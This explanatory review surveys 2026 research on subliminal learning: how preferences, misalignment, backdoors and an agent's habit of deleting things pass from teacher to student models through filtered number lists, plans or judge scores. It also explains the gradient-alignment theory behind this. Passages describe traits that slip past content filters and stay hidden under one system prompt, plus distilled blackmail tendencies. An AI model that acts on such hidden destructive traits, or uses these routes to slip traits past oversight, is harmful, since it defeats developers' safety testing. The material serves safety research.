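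Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation because that kind of transfer depends on shared starting weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, and the replication used models from different companies.

Another possibility is that the student learns from the answers that it is Gemini, then behaves as it expects Gemini to behave based on what it read before SFT. DeepMind doubts that a single sense of being Gemini is responsible, because the three traits responded differently to the same changes. In the replication, the researcher tested a version of this idea by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The retrained Qwen student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but its distress did not fall. This fits the earlier finding that a Qwen model could call itself Claude and keep its own political positions.

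The two remaining explanations are harder to tell apart. The student may be doing ordinary generalization from mild examples that filters miss, such as a slightly apologetic answer that nobody would call distressed. Or it may infer what sort of assistant would write all of these answers and adopt that whole character, including traits the answers never show. This second explanation, called the persona selection model, doesn't require the student to be able to identify the character by name.

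DeepMind tested how the traits changed as it randomly replaced more of Olmo's answers with Gemini's. Date confusion rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to Gemini's share of the data, while blackmail rose earlier and less regularly. The team treats this as mild evidence for the persona explanation. But we would also expect a gradual rise if each of Gemini's answers carried a small trace of the trait.

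The stricter distress filter doesn't settle the matter either. Of the 977 additional examples it caught, 93% never received a rating above 2 out of 10, so the remaining examples could have contained even fainter traces of distress. The results on Chinese politics seem to favour the persona explanation more, because the training data contained almost nothing about China. But early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may have carried the trait, and a filter for China alone would have missed those.

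## Preferences passed through lists of numbers

A filter for ordinary text can always miss a faint trace of a trait, so the Gemini experiments could not settle which of two explanations was right. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained students on lists of numbers instead of text. The students could still come to prefer their teacher's favourite animal, an effect the researchers named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the paper in 2026, and several groups have since repeated the experiment.

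### The experiment

The teacher is a chat model with a system prompt, an instruction that it receives before every conversation. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) uses one that begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time" and then asks the model to put this love into its answers.

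The teacher then writes lists of numbers. In an example from *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), the prompt contains the start of a sequence (998, 799, 388) and a request for exactly 30 random three-digit numbers. The completion begins "345, 210, 789, 432, 678, 521, 847".

Van der Weijden and colleagues collected 30,000 completions from each teacher. They discarded every completion that wasn't a correctly formatted list, a filter that removed 23% to 38% of the number data in the original experiment. They then drew 10,000 of the remaining lists, so that every student trained on the same amount of data. The student was a fresh copy of the teacher model, without the instruction about owls. After training, it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

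A control student trains on lists from the same model when it has no favourite animal. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original result for Qwen2.5-7B, and their clearest example used a politician instead of an animal. The student of a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

A simple classifier could barely tell the biased teacher's lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where guessing gives 0.50. Even so, in some models the frequencies of the numbers alone can carry much of the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's lists with a random one drawn at those rates. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the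 transfer in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more in OLMo.

Cloud and colleagues also passed traits through computer code and written-out reasoning, and Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) repeated the result with code in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Van der Weijden and colleagues tried chess moves, which generally gave weaker transfer than numbers. They had not checked that the moves were legal, so noise in the data may partly explain this. In their tests with numbers, transfer became stronger when they limited each number to two digits, and stronger still with one, although they had expected shorter numbers to carry less information about the teacher.

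The original experiments also covered misalignment, a general tendency to give harmful answers. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same design, in which a misaligned teacher writes the lists, and count the student's malicious responses. Morgulis and Hewitt describe the published effects as modest and diffuse, because the student becomes somewhat worse in general without acquiring a specific harmful aim. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) finds that students of a misaligned teacher become more misaligned but remain less so than the teacher. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that skills and backdoors can also pass from teacher to student.

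### Which models pass a preference on

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass preferences between different base models, so most explanations start from the weights that teacher and student share. But shared weights are not always enough. When Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its preference with a system prompt, they got meaningful transfer in Qwen2.5-7B but not in DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B or Phi-3-mini. They got it in all four models when they used a steering vector instead. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a smaller effect in Gemma than in Qwen and almost none in Ministral.

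Transfer across models doesn't always fail, either. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students from small base models under many training settings. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. By chance, this share would rarely exceed about 4%. In the table, "initial weights" means the random weights a model had before its original training.

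| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain of those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

A preference can therefore pass from one model to another, but usually so weakly that a smaller study would miss it. The gains in the table cover only the students that beat every control, so the typical effect across all students is even smaller. Swapping teacher and student also changed the strength of transfer, sometimes by a lot.

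### Which preferences pass

Even within one model, only some preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found no transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The preference for peacocks did not appear after two passes through the data but did after ten, so some reported failures may be due to too little training. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used paraphrased sentences instead of numbers, reports strong transfer for two of five animals, weak transfer for two and no significant effect for one.

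Van der Weijden and colleagues found significantly stronger transfer for politicians than for animals. In Qwen, students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control student did. Qwen students of teachers with an animal preference gave a single clear answer only about half the time, compared with 99% for the controls, which may explain some of these lower rates.

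More complicated opinions are harder to pass on. Morgulis and Hewitt found that statements such as "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer from a teacher with a system prompt. A steered teacher did raise the probability that its student gave such statements, but the probability stayed low.

A student may also pick up the subject of its teacher's preference but not the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared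 with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

### Spillover to similar preferences

Most of these studies ask only whether the student acquired its teacher's own preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also measured what happened to 29 alternatives. For a teacher with trait $z$, they define the effect on answer $z'$ as

$$SL(z,z') = \text{mean}_q\ \ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z'\mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z'\mid q)}$$

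where $q$ runs over ten questions such as "What's your favorite color?" and the probabilities are the student's before and after training. A value of 0.69 means that the answer has become about twice as likely.

A teacher that preferred emerald raised its student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Zhao and Zhong tested 30 traits in each of 30 settings, which covered colours, animals and cities, several models, and carriers that included numbers, chemical symbols and Python code. In 678 of the 900 cases, as with emerald, another answer gained more than the teacher's trait. The teacher's trait gained the most in the other 222, compared with about 30 expected by chance, so the lists do carry information about the specific trait. In all 30 settings, the rest of the effect was concentrated on related answers, such as other greens or similar animals.

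The spillover changes during training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gave "blue" 88.5% of the probability among the 30 colours. After 43 steps, blue had become less likely with 29 of the 30 teachers, and most other colours had gained, whatever the teacher's favourite. Differences between teachers emerged later. With a teacher whose favourite was vermilion, four reds had gained similar amounts over the control student by step 50. By the end, red had gained 10.89 nats, making it more than 50,000 times as likely as in the control student. Scarlet had gained 6.21 nats and vermilion only 0.16. That made vermilion about 1.2 times as likely as in the control student, so a test of vermilion alone would have shown almost no effect.

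### Ten generations

When one student's output trains another student, the preference could fade or persist. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten such steps. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short examples of choosing owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any output that contained a letter. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, had it write the lists for the next copy, and so on. They ran three such chains and tested every generation with 20 questions that asked it to choose an animal, sampling three answers to each.

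The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer, their first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The largest drop came at the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers.

These chains were favourable cases, because the researchers chose two of the three knowing that a high share of their teachers' completions passed the filter. That share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in random seed. A further chain, whose teacher answered mostly in words, never passed the preference on.

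Vo and colleagues also looked for the preference in the models' activations. Let $h_M$ be model $M$'s activations at the end of a question, and $v$ the average direction in which learning to love owls had moved the teachers' activations, scaled to length 1. The probe score is

$$v\cdot(h_M - h_{\text{base}})$$

which measures how far a student has moved from the original model in the teachers' direction. For each chain, $v$ came only from the teachers of the other two. At one of the later layers, the first students kept 71% to 80% of their teacher's score, and the tenth generation still had 56% to 58%. From the first generation on, the score fell in proportion to $k^{-0.11}$, where $k$ is the generation, so doubling the length of a chain would cost only about 7%.

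Every generation had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, but the probe score stayed positive on every question, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' score. The teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of answers without the prompt. With a different system prompt, which identified them as ChatGPT, the students mentioned owls in three of 180 answers.

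A direction unrelated to owls also gave positive probe scores, so a positive score alone does not prove a hidden preference for owls. Vo and colleagues therefore took the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, and used it to steer the original model. With no system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. When they repeated the procedure with a student from a chain that never had the preference, the steered model never mentioned owls. The student from the owl chain evidently still contained something that could produce the behaviour, even where it never mentioned owls itself.

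The default system prompt works much like a backdoor's trigger, although nobody planted it. A developer who tests a student under one system prompt may miss the trait, then release the student under another prompt that brings it out. Behavioural tests should at least include the system prompt used in the student's training. The probe can't generally replace these tests, because building it required the teachers and knowledge of what to look for.

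### Agents that delete things

A preference for owls is harmless, but an agent (a model that acts through software tools) could inherit a dangerous habit. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) made a teacher by training Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports. A filter removed any plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", and the researchers trained a fresh copy of Llama, the student, on the rest.

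The test used 100 ambiguous tasks. For example, an agent dealing with a suspicious file could delete it or do something reversible, such as archiving it. In one version of the test, the agent only wrote a plan. In the other, it could investigate first, and its actions took effect in a simulated system.

| Model | Destructive action first, plan only (%) | Runs ending in destruction, actions carried out (%) |
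|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Student, teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4 | 5.4 |
| Student, teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Student, teacher trained to delete | 35.5 | 33.9 |

The third row is the best control because its teacher trained on the same tasks, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one. Even a teacher trained on random tasks raised the first figure to 16.4%, apparently because students learn from short plans to act at once. This effect disappeared when the agent could investigate first.

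The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the deletion student gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the plan-only test. The filter removed 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the students trained on different amounts of data. The choice of surviving tasks may itself have carried information. Plans about files and accounts are much closer to the trait than numbers are, so some of the transfer could be ordinary generalization from cues that the filter missed. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher also chose destruction more often on average than the original Qwen, though not in every run.

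The students mostly respected explicit instructions not to destroy anything. Dang and colleagues used TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks, to test for a habit of giving every user full access to a file. This was the student's first permission change in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions. It was never the original model's first change, but two cases are too few to rule out chance.

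### Images

Preferences can also pass between models that process images as well as text. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained one teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal, and a control teacher to choose that animal half the time. For each image of coloured shapes, both teachers then counted the shapes and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as 25 to 49 for three or four shapes. The researchers kept only images for which both teachers followed the rule, so the students' training data differed only in which numbers the teachers picked.

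The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When choosing among pictures of six animals, the control student picked the panda 30.5% of the time, while the student of the teacher that preferred pandas picked it 40.4% of the time. That gap shrank to 1.6 points when the teachers sampled their numbers at random instead of always writing the most likely ones. Preferences for facial features, such as beards or headwear, passed more weakly, with gains of 1.3 to 3.5 points, some of which were not distinguishable from zero. The panda student's explanations of its choices also shared more words with the teacher's than the control student's did, even when all three models had picked the same picture.

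Amjith and colleagues tested whether preferences passed through number lists also affect generated images. They trained Qwen3-VL on 100,000 number lists from each teacher, then used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator, Qwen-Image. With a student whose teacher preferred leopards, the prompt "A spotted animal" produced leopards 9.4 percentage points more often than with the original model. Students of teachers that preferred cats, owls, lions or tigers showed similar effects, of about 4 to 9 points. Preferences for colours and artistic styles changed the results by less than one point.

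The difference seems to come from how the generator uses the prompt. Training shifts the student's activations by roughly the same amount at every word, which can change which animal appears. The colour of a dress depends mainly on the activations at the word "dress", where the shift is too small to matter. As with the answers in text, students of a teacher that hated cats produced more cats than the original model. The increase was 8 to 15 points, compared with 17 to 25 for students of the teacher that loved cats.

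### A biased judge

In all these cases, the student trained on something its teacher wrote. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, let the student do all the writing. In the common method they used, the student makes eight attempts at each prompt and a judge, itself a language model, gives each attempt $i$ a score $r_i$. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

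$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and the judge was a copy of the same base model with a preference for a particular animal. The judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list, so the experiment is closer to on-policy distillation than to using a judge to grade quality.

In each test, one student trained with a judge biased towards one animal, for example elephants, and an identical student trained with a judge biased towards another, such as tigers. Kim and Choi then compared how far each student had moved towards "elephant" over "tiger". They planned 48 combinations of student, animals, carrier and way of biasing the judge, but excluded two because too few of the lists were valid. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved reliably towards its judge's animal, and one more narrowly missed the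 threshold. Six of these 18 combinations used numbers as the carrier.

The effects are tiny. If $\Delta B$ is the change in $\ln p(\text{elephant}) - \ln p(\text{tiger})$ during training, the measure is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\big)$$

A value of 0.035, well within the reported range, means that the odds of "elephant" over "tiger" differ between the two students by a factor of only $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. In several of the 17 combinations, how often the students named the animals changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

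The transfer disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, which shows that this part caused it. On lists of numbers, the judges' animal preferences appeared as a preference for larger or smaller values, which was mostly the same whether a judge loved or hated the animal. Judges from a different model family also scored lists differently depending on their favourite animal, but they favoured different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer. Kim and Choi then replaced the animal preferences with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that some of these tendencies reached the students' answers.

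## Why a shared starting point matters: a digit classifier taught without digits

In most of the number-list experiments, a preference passed strongly only when the student started from the same weights as its teacher. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this and illustrated it with a student network far simpler than a language model, which learns to classify handwritten digits by imitating outputs unrelated to digits.

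### The experiment

The network passes a 28-by-28-pixel image through two hidden layers to a final layer, which produces ten class scores, one for each digit, and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. Its loss uses only the class scores, but the extra outputs also change during training because the network computes them from the same hidden layers.

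The student starts from the random weights that the teacher had before training. It receives images of random noise and learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs for them. The loss doesn't include the student's class scores, and its training uses no digits or labels. The researchers then show it real digits and read its class scores.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment 100 times with three extra outputs. The students classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, used a smaller network with one hidden layer and 20 extra outputs, and varied the conditions.

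| Student | Test digits correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2 |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layer trains | 73.1 |
| Same initial weights, only the extra outputs' final layer trains | 8.4 |
| Different initial weights | 9.5 |
| No training | 8.4 |

Changes to the hidden layer therefore explain why the student gives mostly correct answers. The weights in its final layer that produce the class scores still have their random starting values.

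Students also pick up their teacher's peculiarities. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained teachers on digits with systematically wrong labels, for example by shifting every label by a fixed amount. Their students gave the same wrong labels more often than chance, so they had learned more than a general sensitivity to shapes.

### The gradient-alignment theorem

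Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, restate Cloud and colleagues' theorem for this network. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share, and suppose that training moves the teacher a small distance $D$, to $\theta_0 + D$. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the outputs that the student will imitate on input $x$, and $J(x)$ for their derivative with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. For a small $D$,

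$$f(x;\theta_0+D) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,D$$

so $J(x)D$ is the amount by which the teacher's training changed those outputs. The student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, averaged over the inputs:

$$L_S(\theta) = \text{mean}_x\ \tfrac12\,\big\|f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+D)\big\|^2$$

At $\theta_0$, the direction that lowers this loss fastest is

$$-\nabla L_S(\theta_0) \approx G\,D, \qquad G = \text{mean}_x\ J(x)^\top J(x)$$

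The student's first step is a small multiple of $GD$. How far this goes in the teacher's direction depends on the product of the two vectors:

$$D\cdot(G\,D) = \text{mean}_x\ \|J(x)\,D\|^2 \ \ge\ 0$$

A mean of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's training left the imitated outputs unchanged on every input. Otherwise, the student's first step moves it partly in the direction the teacher moved.

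If the teacher took a single gradient step on its own loss $L_T$, then $D = -\varepsilon\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. A student step of $\eta\,GD$ then changes the teacher's loss by about

$$\nabla L_T\cdot(\eta\,G\,D) = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,D\cdot(G\,D)\ \le\ 0$$

To first order, then, imitating the teacher cannot raise the student's loss on the teacher's objective, $L_T$, and usually lowers it. This holds regardless of what $L_T$ measures or what the inputs $x$ are. The loss could measure digit classification or a preference for owls, and the inputs could be noise or requests for numbers.

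It does assume that both steps are small enough for the linear approximation, and that the student starts at exactly $\theta_0$, so that the same $J$ applies to both networks. The use of squared error matters less because, as Madl shows, other losses place an additional matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, and for the usual loss on soft labels that matrix also keeps the product from becoming negative. The last result also assumes that the teacher took a single step. After many steps, $D$ no longer points straight down the slope of $L_T$ at $\theta_0$, and moving partly along $D$ may not lower the loss.

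### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, $(a, b)$, that both start at zero. Its task output is $a$ and its extra output is $a + 2b$. Training the teacher raises $a$ by 1, which also raises its extra output by 1.

The derivative of the extra output is $(1, 2)$, and $GD$ is also $(1, 2)$, so the student moves in that direction. It stops at $(0.2, 0.4)$, when its extra output reaches 1. Its task output has risen by 0.2, a fifth of the teacher's gain, although its loss did not include the task output.

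Now suppose a student's extra output is $-a + 2b$. To raise it by 1, this student moves along $(-1, 2)$ and ends at $(-0.2, 0.4)$. It matches the teacher's extra output just as well, but its task output has moved in the wrong direction. In a large network with random weights unrelated to its teacher's, some changes help with the task and others hurt, and the student stays near chance.

The extra outputs of unrelated networks also differ before the teacher has learned anything, a problem the example leaves out. Much of the student's training then goes into closing this initial gap, which has nothing to do with digits.

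Adding outputs helps the student. If the model has a second extra output, $a - b$, the teacher's training also raises it by 1. Only the weights $(1, 0)$ match both outputs, so a student that imitates both gets the teacher's full gain. In the digit experiment, the student's accuracy rose sharply as Li and colleagues increased the number of extra outputs from one to about ten, then levelled off at no more than about 83%.

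In a real network, $J$ also varies from one input to the next, so a single output on many inputs can substitute for several outputs. Brockers and colleagues' students reached about 83% with one extra output and enough noise images. With only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, they reached at most about 29%, even with more outputs.

### Whether the alignment lasts

In practice, the teacher and student both take many steps. Madl compared the student's actual first step with the predicted $GD$. The cosine between them was 0.98 when the teacher had moved only a little and fell to 0.87 as it moved further, so the approximation holds fairly well for the student's first step even after the teacher has trained a lot. But the theorem does not apply to the student's second step, because the student's weights are no longer $\theta_0$.

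Kitkana and Arora therefore measured, at each step of the student's training, how closely the gradient of the imitation loss aligned with the gradient that would have improved the student's digit classification. The two pointed partly the same way on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075. Two random directions in the space of the network's roughly 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. The overlap is small but usually positive, so it can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

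They then tested whether this overlap was responsible for the learning. If $g$ is the imitation gradient and $t$ the digit gradient, they replaced $g$ with

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

whenever $g\cdot t$ was positive. Average accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the students imitated the extra outputs as well as before. The two-weight example shows how both can happen. If the student may not move along $a$, it moves along $b$ alone and reaches $(0, 0.5)$, which gives the right extra output and no gain on the task.

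This is strong evidence that the alignment causes the learning, though the intervention may do slightly more than cancel the alignment. It removes helpful overlaps and leaves harmful ones, which may be why the students' loss on digits rose during training. The method also needs labelled examples of the trait, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a defence.

Weakening the alignment did not stop the transfer. In another test, Kitkana and Arora penalized students for moving their extra outputs away from the starting values. The penalty was at full strength in the first pass through the data, then gradually weakened. It reduced the alignment early on, but the students still reached 49.0% because they learned faster as the penalty faded.

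### What the kernel account adds

The theorem compares movements of weights, which do not show directly how training on noise changes the answer to a digit. Li and colleagues follow the outputs instead. Let $J_z(x)$ be the derivative of the class scores for digit $x$, and $J_h(u)$ the derivative of the extra outputs for noise image $u$. They define a cross-task kernel

$$K(x,u) = J_z(x)\,J_h(u)^\top$$

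which gives the effect on the class scores for $x$ of training the extra outputs on $u$. If the teacher took one gradient step on $x$, and $s$ is the change in class scores that would lower its loss fastest, then one student step on $u$ changes the student's class scores in proportion to

$$K\,K^\top s$$

The product of this change with $s$ is $\|K^\top s\|^2$, which again cannot be negative. The result is the same as the theorem's, but the kernel can be split into parts:

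$$K(x,u) = W_z\,\big[J_g(x)\,J_g(u)^\top\big]\,W_h^\top$$

Here $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the final layers for the class scores and the extra outputs, and $J_g$ is the derivative of the last hidden layer, which they share. If nothing below the final layers can change, the middle part is zero, which is why training only the extra outputs' final layer had no effect. The number of extra outputs limits the rank of $W_h$, and therefore how many directions of change in the hidden layer the student can learn from.

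The middle part also depends on the inputs, and is large when the network's outputs on noise and on digits are sensitive to the same weights. Li and colleagues found that students learned more from random noise than from real digits, and that a constant image did not work. They attribute this to the variety of the inputs, because noise varies the hidden layer's activations in every direction, while digits resemble one another. This explanation is less convincing for real digits, which should overlap with the test digits at least as well as noise does.

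For training over many steps, Li and colleagues split the change in class scores into one term that always helps and two that may not. Those two terms come from the drift of the weights and from the teacher's training on other digits. If they behave like random noise, they average out while the helpful term builds up, which would explain the weak but lasting alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured. But this averaging is an assumption that the algebra does not prove.

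They also tried to test the account in Qwen2.5-7B, using a teacher that preferred cats. A student trained on the teacher's number lists named cats in 91% of its answers, compared with 3% for the control student. The figure was 63% when the student trained on the teacher's short responses to random words, and 34% when it trained on responses to medical questions. This order fits the idea that varied inputs transfer more of the preference, but the medical prompts came from a pool of only 30 questions, so that student's data may simply have been more repetitive.

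In a further test, the student had to match only some of the 3,584 numbers in the teacher's last hidden layer. It named cats about 6% of the time when it matched one number chosen at random, 50% to 63% of the time when it matched two to five, and about 88% of the time when it matched 500, which was close to the teacher's own rate. Matching a few numbers is therefore enough to pass on a single preference.

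### Which weights have to match

Li and colleagues conclude that shared initial weights are strictly necessary. But their failed student differed from its teacher in every layer, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Brockers and colleagues re-randomized one part of the student at a time. Students with new weights in both hidden layers but the original final layer learned less efficiently, though they still learned the digits if they had enough extra outputs. Students with new weights for the class scores stayed at chance no matter how many extra outputs they had. New weights for the extra outputs severely reduced the effect.

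The theorem no longer applies when the hidden layers are new, so transfer must work in another way. Each extra output is a fixed mixture of the values in the last hidden layer. A student that reproduces enough of these mixtures on enough inputs has to reproduce much of the teacher's hidden layer, whatever weights it started from. If it computes its class scores from that layer in the same way as the teacher, it can classify digits. Transfer worked even when the student was a convolutional network, which processes images differently from its teacher.

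Brockers and colleagues also calculated how much mismatch the original mechanism can tolerate. Suppose that teacher and student share all their weights except for random noise added to the student's extra-output layer, and let $r$ be the size of that noise relative to the layer's own weights. For small $r$, the average cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's movement is at most

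$$\frac{\cos_0}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

where $\cos_0$ is its value without noise. Noise half as large as the weights would therefore cost at least 11% of the alignment. The limit matched measurements in the first hidden layer well, but alignment in the second fell faster.

Identical starting weights don't guarantee that the student will learn to classify digits, either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still classified digits well, but its student's accuracy collapsed. This happened mainly because the student's extra-output layer drifted randomly during training, so it no longer combined the hidden values the way the teacher's did.

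For language models, they suggest that the vocabulary plays both roles, with number tokens as the extra outputs and animal names as the class scores. A student might then inherit a preference from a model with different hidden layers but a similar final layer. They did not test this.

### Random connections and weight noise

The digit network starts from random weights, so its extra outputs have no meaningful connection to digits. A language model's weights reflect the text it was trained on, so a preference might affect its numbers through real associations. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that accidental connections matter more. In their account, the teacher works like a random network when it turns an instruction about owls into a slightly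 different distribution of numbers. The student can pick up the owl preference from those numbers only because it has the same accidental connections.

They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of two models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, before introducing any preference. The noise's standard deviation was 10% of each weight matrix's standard deviation in Gemma and 15% in Llama, about as much as the models could tolerate and still follow instructions. The same noisy copy then served as both teacher and student. Averaged over ten random seeds, the noise made the change in preference 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama. If meaningful associations carried the preference, the noise should have blurred them and weakened the transfer. The noise alone hardly changed the models' favourite animals.

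The theorem is compatible with this result because it requires only that $J$ be the same in both models, not that it reflect anything meaningful. But the experiment does not prove that accidental connections carry the preference in an unaltered model. Noise may also have made the models' choice of numbers easier to disturb, so that any instruction had a larger effect. A better test would add different noise to the teacher and the student, which should weaken transfer if shared accidental connections carry the preference. Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the experiment, which for Llama left out the attention weights, and they generally tested only eight animals.

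The random-network account would also explain why shuffling the numbers usually destroys the effect, since a random network can respond very differently to slightly different data. In small Pythia models, though, lists that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers still passed on much of the preference. Zhao and Zhong also found that the preference spilled over from emerald to other greens, which shows that meaning plays some part. Perhaps accidental connections carry the signal to "emerald", and the student's ordinary associations spread it from there.

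### How much passes

The theorem gives only the sign of the effect. A student that moves a millionth of the way towards its teacher satisfies it, and nobody would notice the change. Madl proposes predicting the size from what he calls coverage, the cosine between the student's first step and the teacher's movement:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{D\cdot(G\,D)}{\|D\|\,\|G\,D\|}$$

In the two-weight example, coverage is 0.45 with one extra output and 0.89 with two, but it is far smaller in digit networks. Madl distilled students on 54 kinds of noise and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between coverage and the students' eventual accuracy. The unnormalized product, with $D$ scaled to length 1, did not predict accuracy at all, so accuracy depended on the share of the student's movement that went in the teacher's direction.

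Madl also predicted the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students, and the predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Students trained on noise with only fine detail reached 82.5%, close to the 81.5% predicted from its coverage of 0.056, although he had expected this noise to work badly. In a separate test, he mixed two kinds of noise to raise coverage from 0.012 to 0.042, and accuracy rose from 12% to 54%.

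Coverage is less useful for language models. When Madl gave pretrained models a preference for a particular word, the preference passed from teacher to student through related words in the vocabulary, whether or not the two had the same initial weights. Changing the coverage would not have prevented this.

Training the teacher for longer does not always increase transfer either. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that moving the teacher further from the shared weights gives the student a clearer signal at first. Over a longer training run, however, the student can match the visible outputs by changing its weights in directions unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

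### Sampled text and other optimizers

The students trained on number lists learn from sampled text, but with enough of it the average gradient is nearly the same as with soft labels. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) uses teachers with a steering vector to examine why students still need so many lists. It finds that with either kind of label, the first gradient can point well away from the teacher's movement because multiplying by $G$ distorts the direction. Undoing this multiplication corrected much of the error.

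Further training also corrects it. In the example with two extra outputs, the student's first step is along $(2, 1)$, but it eventually reaches $(1, 0)$. With sampled text, further training also makes the student fit the random choices in the lists, and at some point this noise outweighs the benefit of the better direction. Using more lists delays that point. Training on soft labels, the teacher's full probabilities, needs much less text. When Tang and colleagues trained Pythia students this way, a few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

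The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language-model training uses optimizers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately. That scaling can turn the student away from the teacher's direction, so the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, Adam seems to help transfer. Kitkana and Arora used it in the digit experiment, and Blank and colleagues found that preferences did not pass between language models under plain gradient descent, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates. Adam is not essential, though, since Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate.

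### Models that are similar but not identical

The starting point in the theorem is the set of weights at the beginning of distillation. Two Pythia models that began with the same random weights but were trained on their data in different orders have different weights by then, so the theorem does not explain the weaker transfer that still occurs between them.

A teacher can fail to pass on a preference even when the student starts as an exact copy of the same model. Tang and colleagues took snapshots of Pythia-160M during its original training and used each as the starting point for both a teacher and a student. Teachers made from early snapshots already had nearly perfect preferences, but transfer through number lists stayed weak for much of the original training before rising sharply. The teacher made from the snapshot at 85,000 steps passed its preference more strongly to later snapshots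 than to a copy of its own starting snapshot.

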